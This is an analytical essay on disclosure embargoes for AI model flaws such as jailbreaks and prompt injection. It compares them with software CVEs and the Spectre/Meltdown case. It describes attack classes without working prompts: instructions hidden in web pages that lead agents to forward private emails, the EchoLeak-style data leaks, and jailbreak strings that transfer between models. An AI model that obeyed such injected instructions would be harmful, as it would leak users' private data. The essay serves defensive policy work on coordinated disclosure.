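If AI had already made 90 days far too long to keep a flaw secret, public records should show faster attacks and, one would hope, faster fixes. Lbath and colleagues looked for both in November 2026. The number of CVE records had more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

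Fixes, however, still took about as long as before. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 fixed cases. Chrome was faster, and its median fell slightly, from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, Chrome fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days.

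The Zero Day Initiative's medians are just below the 120 days it gives vendors. Vendors may be working towards the deadline, in which case shorter deadlines would help. But the figures would look the same if repairs simply took that long, and then a 60-day limit would have made more than half of these flaws public before they were fixed.

The number of reports matters too. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders reported to them in bulk. For smaller, carefully selected sets of reports, the share fixed was 58% to 94%. The programmes had different targets and ran for different lengths of time, so the way finders sent the reports may explain only part of the gap. Still, a 30-day deadline on a large batch of reports would probably make many flaws public before they were fixed. Some severe bugs that Anthropic reported are already past its old 90-day limit, and it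 is giving their maintainers another 30 days before publishing them.

Lbath and colleagues found no clear acceleration in attacks either. Among flaws that entered CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed by the day of the record, with no trend. This share is the best available evidence about embargoes, because more attacks should begin before publication if attackers were finding many more embargoed flaws.

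The security company Mandiant, by contrast, found that the average time from patch to first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five in 2023 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. But most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

The records may lag behind events, and they include only attacks that somebody noticed. One laboratory's AI model has built browser attacks from public patches within hours, so the danger that worries Silvanovich is real even if criminals haven't used this method much. The case for shorter deadlines depends mainly on what attackers could soon do. Project Zero's gradual cut suits that uncertainty better than Anthropic's sudden one, although Anthropic's exceptions for flaws that are hard to fix will soften the change.

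### When the fix is a training run

A flaw in a model can have several repair dates. A developer may be able to retrain a guardrail in under three weeks, update the model in two or three months, and release a better model after six. Each repair reduces the harm by a different amount, so it is hard to say which one should end the embargo.

Nobody has a good estimate of r for model flaws. It could be much higher than for software, because anyone can type a prompt, and a second finder can discover the same weakness with different wording. But some jailbreaks take even experts hours to find.

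A developer that runs its model on its own servers could measure the rate by searching its logs for other people using a reported technique. If it watched 100 reported jailbreaks for 30 days each and outsiders independently found five of them, r would be about 0.0017 a day, and outsiders would find about 14% of jailbreaks kept secret for 90 days. Logs for a single jailbreak would give a much less precise estimate, since r could still be as high as 0.1 a day after 30 days without another sighting. If several developers pooled their figures, finders would have a better estimate than one borrowed from software.

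Publishing a flaw after fixing it is also less risky for a hosted model. The developer can protect every user at once by updating its servers, and attackers can't compare the old weights with the new ones. They can test which prompts have stopped working, but that reveals far less than a software patch does. These advantages don't apply to a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### Three ways to set the date

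Suppose a researcher discovers that a model tends to follow instructions hidden in web pages when they are written in a particular style. An attacker could use this to make agents built on the model forward private emails. A guardrail can catch most of these instructions, but only retraining would make the model itself more resistant. The researcher reports the flaw on Monday 11 January 2027. The developer expects to update its guardrail on 1 February, retrain the model by 1 April and release a new model on 10 July.

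The researcher could set a fixed deadline of 90 days, as Project Zero does for software, or a shorter one, such as the 60 days Transluce generally allows for security vulnerabilities. Nobody then has to decide what counts as a fix, which is an even bigger advantage for a model than for software. But users learn nothing for three months, even though the guardrail could have made it safe to warn them after three weeks.

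An embargo could also end when the new model comes out. This might appeal to the developer, because it could announce the problem and the improvement together. But the developer controls the release date and may move it for commercial reasons. The new model may also have the same weakness.

A staged embargo has separate dates for the warning and the details. The researcher publishes nothing until the developer has updated its guardrail. The two then publish a general notice, which describes the danger and what customers can do about it, but not the style of writing that causes it. The details follow on a fixed date.

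The table compares the three. Its last two columns give the expected number of days when someone else knows about the flaw but users have not been warned, using the same formula as before.

| Type of embargo | Users get a warning | Details become public | Unwarned days at 5.7% a year | Unwarned days at 50% in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 90 days | 11 April | 11 April | 0.6 | 25 |
| Until the next model | 10 July | 10 July | 2.6 | 83 |
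| Staged | 1 February | 11 April | 0.04 | 1.6 |

The choice between waiting for the next model and following the staged plan hardly matters if rediscovery is as rare as RAND estimated. If rediscovery is common, waiting exposes users for 83 days on average, compared with less than two days under the staged plan. Nobody knows which rate applies, so the staged plan is safer, provided the notice doesn't reveal the method.

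### A staged embargo with dates

The developer and the researcher agree on the dates at the start, before either knows how well the repairs will go.

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | The researcher reports the flaw and keeps back some variants for testing |
| 26 January | 15 | If the developer has not replied, the researcher contacts a coordinator such as CERT/CC |
| 1 February | 21 | The developer updates its guardrail, and the notice goes out the same day |
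| 10 February | 30 | Last date for the notice, even without a new guardrail |
| 1 April | 80 | The developer finishes retraining, and the researcher tries the held-back variants |
| 11 April | 90 | The researcher publishes the details and the success rates before and after each repair |

The notice might say that web pages can make agents built on this model send private data, that a new guardrail catches most known attempts, and that customers should require the user's approval before an agent sends email. A travel agency with a booking assistant could act on that the same day.

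**The developer is late.** Suppose the guardrail isn't ready by 10 February. The notice goes out anyway, with an admission that the developer has no protection in place. This is riskier than a notice after the update, because attackers learn where to look. At the faster of the two rates, the chance that somebody finds the flaw between the notice and 11 April is about 37%. If the notice tripled the rate, the chance would be about 75%. But the notice also gives customers the chance to turn off the email tool, and the developer has a good reason to finish on time to avoid such an awkward notice.

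A developer might try to meet the deadline with a filter that blocks only the researcher's examples. The developer would gain very little, because the filter wouldn't delay publication of the details, and the results for the held-back variants would become public with them. The researcher should also test those variants before the notice goes out, so that the notice doesn't promise customers protection they don't have.

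**Somebody else finds the flaw.** On 20 February, the developer sees in its logs that a stranger's web pages are using the same style to collect emails. Project Zero and Anthropic both treat active attacks on software as a separate case, and Anthropic's seven-day limit would be reasonable here too. The developer should tell customers by 27 February that attacks are happening and how to recognise them. The warning may need to include some details of the flaw, but not a working example. If an honest second finder appears, the developer can ask that person to keep to the same dates.

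When these attacks begin, customers under the staged plan have had a warning for 19 days, which the fixed 90-day embargo would not have given them. The stranger also has to get past the new guardrail. The Rapid Response experiment suggests that it would stop most variants, although a determined attacker could keep trying.

**The training run fails.** On 1 April, the retrained model resists the hidden instructions but also refuses ordinary requests to summarise web pages. The developer can't release it and needs two more months. An embargo set to last until retraining succeeded would now run until June, and another failed run would extend it again.

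Under the staged plan, the decision to publish depends on how well the guardrail works. If it stops 99% of the held-back variants, publication will add little danger, and the researcher should go ahead on 11 April. If it stops only 60%, the details could do real damage, so the researcher could allow one 30-day extension, to 11 May, and announce the extension publicly. Without a limit of one, the developer could keep asking for more time, and the publication date would no longer be fixed. If the guardrail is still weak in May, the researcher can publish the success rates and a description of the weakness without the text that triggers it.

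Early public warnings don't suit some flaws. The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT was so simple that describing it would have told readers how to carry it out, so an early warning could only have said that the model might reveal personal data. A public warning about a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions has little value, because readers can't do anything to protect themselves. That warning should go to other developers whose models may have the same weakness, since they can update their guardrails.

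## Flaws shared by a whole class: Spectre and Meltdown as precedent

Some flaws affect many vendors at once because their products are built in the same way. Prompt injection is one, since almost any product that lets a language model read outside text is vulnerable to it. In 2017, researchers found two such flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in the chips inside billions of devices. The researchers and the chip makers kept them secret for seven months. Chip makers have fixed Meltdown in newer chips, but nobody has fully fixed Spectre, and researchers were still publishing new versions of it in August 2026.

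### How a processor leaks secrets by guessing

Fetching one value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles, long enough to do a lot of other work. Suppose a program has to check a customer's age before deciding what to do next, and the age hasn't arrived from memory yet. The processor predicts the outcome of the check from earlier outcomes and continues along the likelier path. This saves time if the prediction is right; otherwise, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. This technique is called speculative execution, and modern high-speed processors rely on it heavily.

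*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that designers assumed a processor's wrong guesses had no effect on security because the processor throws their results away. But the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip that holds recently used data. An attacker's program on the same machine can time its reads of different memory locations, and a fast read means the processor fetched that location recently. If a secret determined which location the processor fetched, the timing reveals part of the secret. With enough repetitions, the attacker can read passwords and encryption keys.

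Meltdown lets an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, without permission. It exploits out-of-order execution, in which the processor runs later instructions early to avoid standing idle. On vulnerable chips, the processor could fetch a value from kernel memory and calculate with it before the permission check took effect. The processor then discarded the calculation, but a trace of it stayed in the cache. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues read protected memory this way at up to 503 kilobytes per second.

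Spectre makes another program leak its own data. A well-written program checks that a request is within bounds before it looks anything up. If past results lead the processor to predict that the check will succeed, it may start on an out-of-bounds request before the check is finished, and the trace again stays in the cache. Horn (2018), the Project Zero researcher who first reported the flaws to chip makers, demonstrated a version that read about 2,000 bytes of kernel memory per second.

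Meltdown worked because the processor could use a value before it finished checking whether the program had permission to read it. A chip designer can make the processor finish the check first and keep the rest of speculative execution. Kocher and colleagues thought the mistake was specific to Intel, but some IBM and Arm processors had it too. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) promised hardware changes later that year, and its newer chips no longer have the original flaw.

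In Spectre, the victim program is allowed to read its own memory, so there is no failed permission check that designers could move earlier. The leak comes from speculation itself, combined with programs sharing parts of the processor. Kocher and colleagues expected virtually any observable effect of the discarded work to leak something, even the time a multiplication takes, so hiding the traces in the cache would not be enough. Switching off speculation would make computers much slower, so chip makers have kept it and tried to block the dangerous cases.

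The chipmakers' first public statements resembled NVIDIA's argument that jailbreaks exploit normal model behaviour. Intel told Horn that the attacks relied on "common properties of modern microprocessors" and did not mean that a chip was working outside its specification. Arm also said that speculation was working as intended. Both statements were accurate, but the flaws still received CVE numbers, one for each of the three variants in Horn's report. Two of those variants are Spectre, which has no complete fix. The CVE system therefore included flaws that arose from normal behaviour and could not be fully fixed, long before anyone proposed assigning CVE numbers to jailbreaks.

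### Seven months of secrecy

Horn reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, but that first report did not include Meltdown. Horn and his colleagues had discussed whether a program could read kernel memory directly, but thought it unlikely. They later tested the idea and reported it before 28 July, when another researcher, Anders Fogh, published a blog post about his own unsuccessful attempt. The basic idea behind Meltdown was therefore public for five of the seven months that the industry kept the working attack secret. Several other researchers found and reported the flaws before publication.

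Under Project Zero's usual deadline, the details would have come out on 30 August 2017. According to Intel, Project Zero extended the date to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on defences. Project Zero lists only ten extensions in 2,103 cases, and this was the longest, at 216 days. The next longest, for a flaw in Samsung's Exynos modems, was 174 days.

More time made sense because no single company could protect users. Chip makers had to update microcode, the low-level processor instructions that they can change after selling the chip. Operating system makers had to rewrite some of their most delicate code, and cloud companies had to install the changes on huge numbers of machines.

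The companies chose to tell as few people as possible. Intel says that before the flaws leaked it informed only companies that could help protect users. It planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. As a result, CERT/CC and US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, learned about the flaws from the public announcement.

Many of the people who had to write the defences also heard very late. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, told a conference that some kernel developers first heard rumours on 25 October, after another operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them. eWeek reported his complaint that Intel dealt separately with SUSE, Red Hat and Canonical, three companies that distribute Linux, and did not let the developers talk to each other until the last week of December. The companies had each produced different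 solutions by then. Intel never told Oracle, and the volunteer project Debian was not allowed to take part. (Kroah-Hartman dated the discovery to July 2017, but Horn's own account shows that Intel had the report by 1 June.)

Public information about the flaws began to appear in November, and outside experts worked out that operating system developers were preparing patches for a serious processor flaw, as SecurityWeek reported. On 3 January, Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) announced the flaws six days before the planned date, explaining that press reports and speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

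At a Senate hearing that July, members of the commerce committee objected that Intel had reportedly alerted customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). MeriTalk reported that Senator John Thune named Huawei as one of the companies that knew before publication. A chip maker that sells worldwide can't easily avoid this problem. Foreign manufacturers may need early notice to protect their customers, and if the chip maker briefs one government, others can ask why it didn't brief them.

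*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (Manion, 2018) gave CERT/CC's view at the same hearing. Manion thought the process had been "reasonably successful", but too concerned with preventing leaks. CERT/CC would have told more vendors and some defenders of critical infrastructure, and accepted a higher risk of early publication. In his experience, information this significant was unlikely to stay secret through such a long embargo anyway.

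Intel argued that telling more companies would probably not have produced defences any sooner. That may be true of hospitals and power companies, which can't rewrite an operating system, but it is much less convincing for the Linux developers. Kroah-Hartman (2018) says in his slides, *Spectre, Meltdown, Forshadow, and Linux*, that late notice to developers delayed the fixes. An embargo is supposed to provide time to write a fix, but the fix takes longer when the embargo excludes people who have to write it.

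Intel later changed its approach. Linux developers received proper notice before a related flaw, Foreshadow, became public in August 2018, and eWeek quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that "Intel has gotten better at this". The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* now sets out a standing process for such cases, with named security officers and encrypted mailing lists.

### Partial defences and what they cost

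Google warned on the first day that no single fix covered all three variants. The main defences each addressed a different part of the problem.

| Defence | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Page-table isolation | Removes most of the kernel's memory from view while an ordinary program runs | Spectre |
| Retpolines | Rewrite certain jumps in a program so that a wrong guess leads into a harmless loop | Spectre variants that don't use those jumps |
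| Fences | Make the processor wait at dangerous points instead of guessing | Any dangerous point the programmer misses |
| Microcode updates | Give the operating system ways to limit the processor's guesses | Variants the update does not cover |

Researchers had designed page-table isolation, originally called KAISER, to defend against a different attack. Lipp and colleagues found that it also largely blocked Meltdown, and all three major desktop operating systems adopted versions of it during the embargo. Fences are harder to use well. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, could insert one at every decision, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would severely reduce performance.

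Early predictions of how much the fixes would slow computers varied widely. SlashGear's *Google Reveals CPU Security Flaw Meltdown And Spectre Details* mentioned reports of a slowdown of 30% or more, while Intel expected at most 2% for an average user. The actual slowdown depended on what a computer was doing. Manion told the Senate that individual users might notice nothing, but that busy servers slowed significantly and some companies might have to buy more of them. *PerSpectron* (2026), which reviews defences against these attacks, still finds that several have high overheads or stop only one variant.

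Some of the first updates did worse than slow computers down. Intel's microcode made computers unstable, and a Windows update prevented some machines with AMD processors from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 mistakenly let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer, which was worse than the flaw it was meant to fix. Manion blamed these problems partly on complexity and partly on lack of notice. He advised operators of industrial control systems not to install the updates without significant testing, and said that individual users might gain little from them. The chairs of two congressional committees made a similar point about notice in *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2018).

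### New variants, new embargoes

Publishing the general problem led other researchers to look for more examples. Three more variants were public by July 2018, and others have kept appearing since. Researchers and vendors have usually treated a new variant as a separate case, with its own embargo, name and defences. The table shows the four cases whose start and end dates are both known.

| Flaw | Start | Public by | Time between |
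|---|---|---|---|
| Spectre and Meltdown | Reported 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 216 days |
| Foreshadow | Found January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | About seven months |
| Branch Privilege Injection | Found September 2024 | 13 May 2025 | About eight months |
| Interrupt Injection | Reported 5 February 2026 | 7 August 2026 | About six months |

The periods for Foreshadow and Branch Privilege Injection start at discovery, so the embargoes may have been shorter. Even so, a seven-month embargo, which was exceptional for Project Zero, seems to have become fairly normal for processor flaws. Silvanovich announced that Project Zero has since abolished its special rule for variants, so a new variant will get the same fixed deadline as any other bug unless the team makes one of its rare exceptions for hardware.

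Several of these later attacks got past defences that vendors had built against the original Spectre. According to All About Industries' *Systemic Weakness CPU Security Vulnerabilities*, Branch Privilege Injection affects Intel processors from 2018 onwards and defeats protections built into the hardware. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) announced a microcode update and said that any slowdown in standard benchmarks was within the normal variation between runs.

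Other defences turned out to protect too few boundaries. Chip makers try to stop one program from influencing the guesses that the processor makes for another. The VMSCAPE paper, whose abstract Semiconductor Engineering reproduces, found that this separation covered the most obvious route from a cloud customer's virtual machine to the host computer but missed others. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said that existing defences could be used, so the remaining work was to apply them in more places. VUSec's *Training Solo*, however, describes attacks that work even if the separation is perfect.

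The attacks published in 2026 are no less serious. Privacy Guides' *Spectre is Back* (2026) reports that Interrupt Injection exposed kernel memory with almost 92% accuracy on a machine with all the modern defences against one kind of Spectre switched on. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another attack stole an access token from a different customer's program on the Cloudflare Workers cloud service at 12 bits per second. Even at that slow rate, stealing a thousand-character token, at eight bits per character, would take only about 11 minutes.

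### Prompt injection has the same kind of cause

Prompt injection also comes from a useful feature, the model's ability to respond to ordinary language. When a user asks a model to summarise an email, the request and the email reach it as one stream of text, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat only the user's part as instructions.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases through web forms, by telling the database which part of its input is a command and which part is data. Current language models have no such boundary, so the Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. It advised companies to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the damage it could do.

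In a post that month about the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI similarly concluded that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It was training an automated attacker to find new injections so that it could make the agent more resistant to them.

Evidence from 2026 gives little reason to revise these assessments. The attacks that Wei and colleagues tested still succeeded often, and SearchLeak followed EchoLeak. This doesn't prove that a solution is impossible, since a new kind of model might separate instructions from data reliably, just as newer processors check permissions in time to stop Meltdown. Until someone builds such a model, it is safer to treat prompt injection like Spectre.

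### Which parts of the precedent carry over

The chip makers were right to publish Spectre while it was still unsolved. Customers could install partial defences, programmers could avoid dangerous patterns, and other researchers could look for variants. People who deploy AI agents need similar warnings, because they can limit what an agent does even if its model never becomes fully resistant. If no one had warned them until there was a complete solution, companies would have connected agents to private data without knowing the risk.

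Layered defences also apply to AI models, and page-table isolation is probably the best example to follow. It lets the processor keep executing speculatively but puts the kernel's secrets out of reach. Limiting the travel agency's booking search to the signed-in customer's records protects other people's bookings in the same way. Guardrails and extra training are more like retpolines and fences, since they mainly block known routes of attack.

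Long embargoes are harder to justify for prompt injection than for Spectre and Meltdown. The chip makers needed months because several industries had to change their products together, and users had almost no protection until they did. The general danger of prompt injection is already public, and companies that run agents can often protect themselves immediately. A longer embargo might be reasonable if someone found a way to make hidden instructions work on almost every model, and each developer needed a training run to resist it. Even then, the developers should agree on an end date and bring the people who have to build the defences into the embargo.

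Disclosing each variant separately works for prompt injection only when the variants take different routes through a product. EchoLeak and SearchLeak used different routes through Copilot, so it made sense to give each its own CVE number and fix. Two differently worded prompts that use the same route don't need separate embargoes any more than two programs exploiting the same Spectre variant do.

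### What an embargo protects when the class is public

Disclosing a class of flaws gives attackers different information from disclosing an instance. "Language models may follow instructions hidden in web pages" describes a class. An instance is a hidden instruction that makes a particular company's agent forward its users' private emails. Once the class is public, an embargo can only keep the instance secret.

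In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), an automated attacker held 15 conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and achieved four jailbreaks, three of them on the first attempt. Owiredu-Ashley reported that the attacker used familiar kinds of framing and that "no novel technical vulnerability was identified", and so did not warn any of the companies before publication. The paper withholds the exact prompts because they could help people misuse the models.

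These decisions are in some tension, because if the exact prompts would help an attacker, they would also help a developer train a guardrail. A class of flaws already being public is a good reason to publish without waiting, but a poor reason not to tell the developers. Owiredu-Ashley could have sent them the prompts on the day the paper came out, with almost no effort. The developers might have learned nothing new, but they were much better placed than Owiredu-Ashley to judge that.

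A processor researcher reported such a case to AMD in 2026, describing a method that builds on known Spectre problems and a tool for finding vulnerable code. In *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026), AMD concluded that the report described no new vulnerability and that its existing guidance still applied. It published this notice anyway and thanked the researcher for coordinating disclosure. Customers who had followed the earlier guidance then knew they didn't need to do anything else.

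An embargo's value for a single flaw depends mainly on how much work the details would save an attacker who already knows the class. Davies's team at UK AISI compared two models. Publishing a working jailbreak for the older model would have saved an equally skilled attacker ten minutes, so keeping it secret would have achieved very little. Publishing one for the newer model would have saved over seven hours, and much more for someone without the team's experience. A new Spectre variant can take specialists months to develop, which helps explain why researchers still accept six-month embargoes for a well-known class.

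An embargo is also more useful when the particular instance can be fixed on its own. EchoLeak belonged to a well-known class, but Microsoft could close the route that let data leave Copilot, and five months of secrecy protected customers' files while it did so. If a researcher only shows that another model sometimes obeys a hidden instruction, the vendor may have no particular route to close, in which case an embargo achieves nothing.

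### When one input fools many models

Some individual attacks behave like flaws shared by a whole class, because they work on models from more than one developer. Owiredu-Ashley cites work by Zou and colleagues, who used an automated search to find strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. These strings can transfer between model families, so the same string may work on models it was never tested on. In Owiredu-Ashley's own tests, one kind of framing succeeded immediately against models from two different companies. Models trained on similar text for similar purposes can end up with similar weaknesses, even if their developers didn't all make the same identifiable mistake.

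The finder of such an attack has to choose which vendors to tell. Manion suggests following the supply chain, starting with the companies that make the original component and can change it, then moving to those that build products from it. Large service providers or operators of critical infrastructure occasionally need notice too. For a jailbreak that transfers, the finder would start with the developers of the models it works on. Companies that run their own copies of those models would come second, because they may have to install a new guardrail themselves.

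Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each company has an independent 2% chance of leaking the secret during the embargo, three companies would keep it about 94% of the time, but fifty would keep it only about 36% of the time. This is why Manion recommends shorter embargoes for wider groups. He also said in 2018 that disclosure between one researcher and one vendor was largely solved, while disclosure involving many vendors "remains unsolved". CERT/CC suggested a more formal network of coordinators, because it did not think a single global coordinator could handle nearly all such cases. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreaks could belong to such a network.

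### Where the comparison fails

Horn could begin with three chip makers, which together made most of the affected processors. A handful of companies run the most widely used AI models, but many others adapt models that anyone can download. The original developer may not know who they are and can't force them to retrain. Telling all of them privately would be close to publishing the flaw. For models with public weights, it often makes more sense to give the main developers and hosting companies a short advance warning, then tell everyone else through a public notice.

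Engineers can also describe Spectre's mechanism precisely. Horn worked out much of how one Intel processor predicts jumps, down to its record of the last 29 jumps a program had taken. This let him explain which guesses were dangerous and suggest where to intervene. The problem remained hard, as later variants show, but researchers could tell whether two attacks used the same weakness. With AI models, researchers usually cannot identify the weights that make a model follow a hidden instruction, which is one reason developers struggle to recognise duplicate reports. Without a known mechanism, a defence's success rate on past attacks is also a weaker guide to how it will perform against new ones.

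The last difference favours AI developers. People keep processors for years, and a chip maker can't rebuild the ones it has already sold. That gave the industry a strong reason to spend months preparing software defences before publishing. A company that runs its own model can add a guardrail for every user in weeks and replace the model in months. An embargo of 216 days could easily outlast the model it was meant to protect. The replacement may inherit the weakness, though, so the finder should try the old attack on it before agreeing to close the case.

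## Withholding details after a flaw is mitigated

Once a software vendor has released a patch, it has little reason to keep the flaw secret for much longer, because attackers can study the patch and defenders need the details. For the software bugs it reports, Anthropic now waits 30 days after the patch to publish full technical details, down from 45. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic also endorsed the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

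Yet Anthropic bars participants in its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks from discussing what they find, even after it has fixed the problem. These positions are consistent only if publishing a fixed jailbreak is more dangerous, or less useful, than publishing a patched software bug.

### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to test this, though they were writing about the misuse of AI research in general, not about jailbreaks. They argue that publication helps both attackers, who want to misuse a technology, and defenders, who protect against misuse, and that the balance varies between fields. How much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much defenders gain depends on what they already know, how many more of them would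 start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Defenders have an advantage in software because a patch can remove a flaw completely and costs almost nothing to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. If a weakness has no good remedy, publishing it helps attackers and leaves defenders with little they can do about it.

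Jailbreaks fit this argument only partly, because developers have become fairly good at fixing the ones they know about. The jailbreak bounty programme 0DIN tests new models against the jailbreaks it has collected. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 of them worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. 0DIN buys jailbreaks, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate that decline. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

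The argument is stronger for models with downloadable weights, since nobody can patch every copy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models using jailbreak techniques already in circulation. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain harmful requests to 18.65% for the same requests with a jailbreak. The increase averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, though three models are too few to say much about small models in general.

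Attackers can also use a jailbreak more easily than most software flaws, since it may be just text to paste into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, which suggests that people don't need to be skilled hackers to do it. But it also suggests that such groups already know some jailbreaks, so publishing another prompt may not help them much.

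The most important difference is probably who can use the details for defence. After a software patch, thousands of administrators, security companies and programmers can act on a technical report, but when a jailbreak affects a hosted model, only the developer can retrain the model or its guardrail. Sending the exact prompt privately to a dozen developers therefore achieves most of what publishing it would. Companies that run their own guardrails would still not get the prompt, and neither would outside researchers, who sometimes build on published attacks, as Breitenbach and Wood did when they found the gap in OpenAI's filter.

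### Six levels of detail

Disclosure is a matter of degree, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out. Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish some of the following and withhold the rest.

| What the finder publishes | Who gains most | What remains dangerous after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users, customers and regulators | Very little, unless nobody suspected that such an attack was possible |
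| Which models it affects | Customers choosing a product, and other developers | Attackers learn which unfixed models to try |
| The general mechanism | Researchers and developers of similar models | A skilled attacker can rebuild the attack or devise a variant |
| Success rates | Anyone judging the fix or comparing products | Attackers learn which methods are worth their time |
| The exact prompt | People who train or test defences | Anyone can paste it into a model without the fix |
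| The harmful output | The few experts who can judge whether it is correct | The text is useful without any model |

Some levels of detail are much more dangerous when disclosed together. An attacker learns almost nothing from a success rate alone, but it can help them choose an attack if the report also names the method and a model that is still vulnerable. Describing the general mechanism of a very simple attack can also reveal the exact prompt, as with the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT.

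How much a fix reduces the danger of publishing a jailbreak prompt depends on where the prompt still works. The developer's new guardrail may miss some variants of the prompt. Older models may remain available through an API, and downloaded copies can stay in use for years. Someone with the weights and enough technical skill can retrain a model to stop refusing altogether, so a published jailbreak mainly helps people without that skill. The danger also depends on what information the unfixed model can provide. A jailbreak that works only on an old chatbot that can't provide useful information about weapons is safe to publish, however reliably it works.

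Harmful output stays just as harmful after the flaw is fixed. If a model has produced correct instructions for making a weapon, they remain correct even after the developer blocks the jailbreak or retires the model. A finder rarely needs to publish any of this text to make a point about the model's safeguards. Even the developer may not need all of it. Barton-Cooper, for example, redacted the chemical weapon instructions in his report to xAI.

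### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, released its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026 with detailed rules on disclosure. It publishes each model's overall grade and its resilience gap, which is the increase in unsafe answers under attack. It publishes results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all eight models. Readers can learn that role-play jailbreaks were among the most effective, but not which model was most vulnerable to them.

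Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, the code that produces them and the identity of the twelve techniques. They publish the rubric for judging answers and the error rates of the automated judges, but not the judges' prompts or settings. Auditors and researchers authorised by MLCommons can see the complete records.

They give two reasons for this. Published attacks could help people misuse models, and a developer could train its model to resist those particular attacks without making it more robust in general. The second reason seems stronger here, because all the techniques came from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions. Withholding them mostly hides which ones were selected, although a tested list of what works would still save an attacker some effort. An earlier benchmark, JailbreakBench, instead required people who submitted attacks to make them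 public.

Because MLCommons fears that developers will train to the test, it also treats them differently from how ordinary coordinated disclosure treats vendors. It thinks developers should learn the general way their model failed, but not receive the test prompts. This makes sense for a benchmark, which has to work again next year, but much less sense for a newly discovered jailbreak, since the developer needs the prompt to build a defence.

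Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the average. For weapons of mass destruction, they don't expect to ever publish anything more detailed than averages across models. They had given child sexual abuse equal scrutiny, but child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse. They now expect to publish those results in a later version.

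They have not done so yet because a member organisation persuaded them to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. The benchmark can't yet provide adequate margins, because its automated judges make too many mistakes and it has only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm. If a model gave unsafe answers to five of 24 prompts, for example, its true rate of unsafe answers could be from about 9% to 40%, even with perfect judges.

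Controlled access is less developed than the rest of the policy. So far it has included a review of the attack code by a consortium member, which is better than no review but not fully independent. MLCommons will reconsider its approach for version 1.1, so these restrictions may not be permanent.

### What bounty participants may say

The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic restrict participants far more than MLCommons does, and their known terms set no date after which participants can speak.

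| Programme | What a participant may publish after a fix |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Nothing without OpenAI's consent, under the April 2026 terms |
| Anthropic, weapons-related jailbreaks | Nothing without Anthropic's express consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The findings, after coordinating the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, ordinary software bugs | The findings, after written confirmation from Anthropic |

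OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) both place all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. Participants must sign an NDA, but the announcement doesn't specify what it covers. Unless OpenAI has narrowed the agreement without announcing it, it still covers the same material. A finder who won't sign has few alternatives, because OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns like this one.

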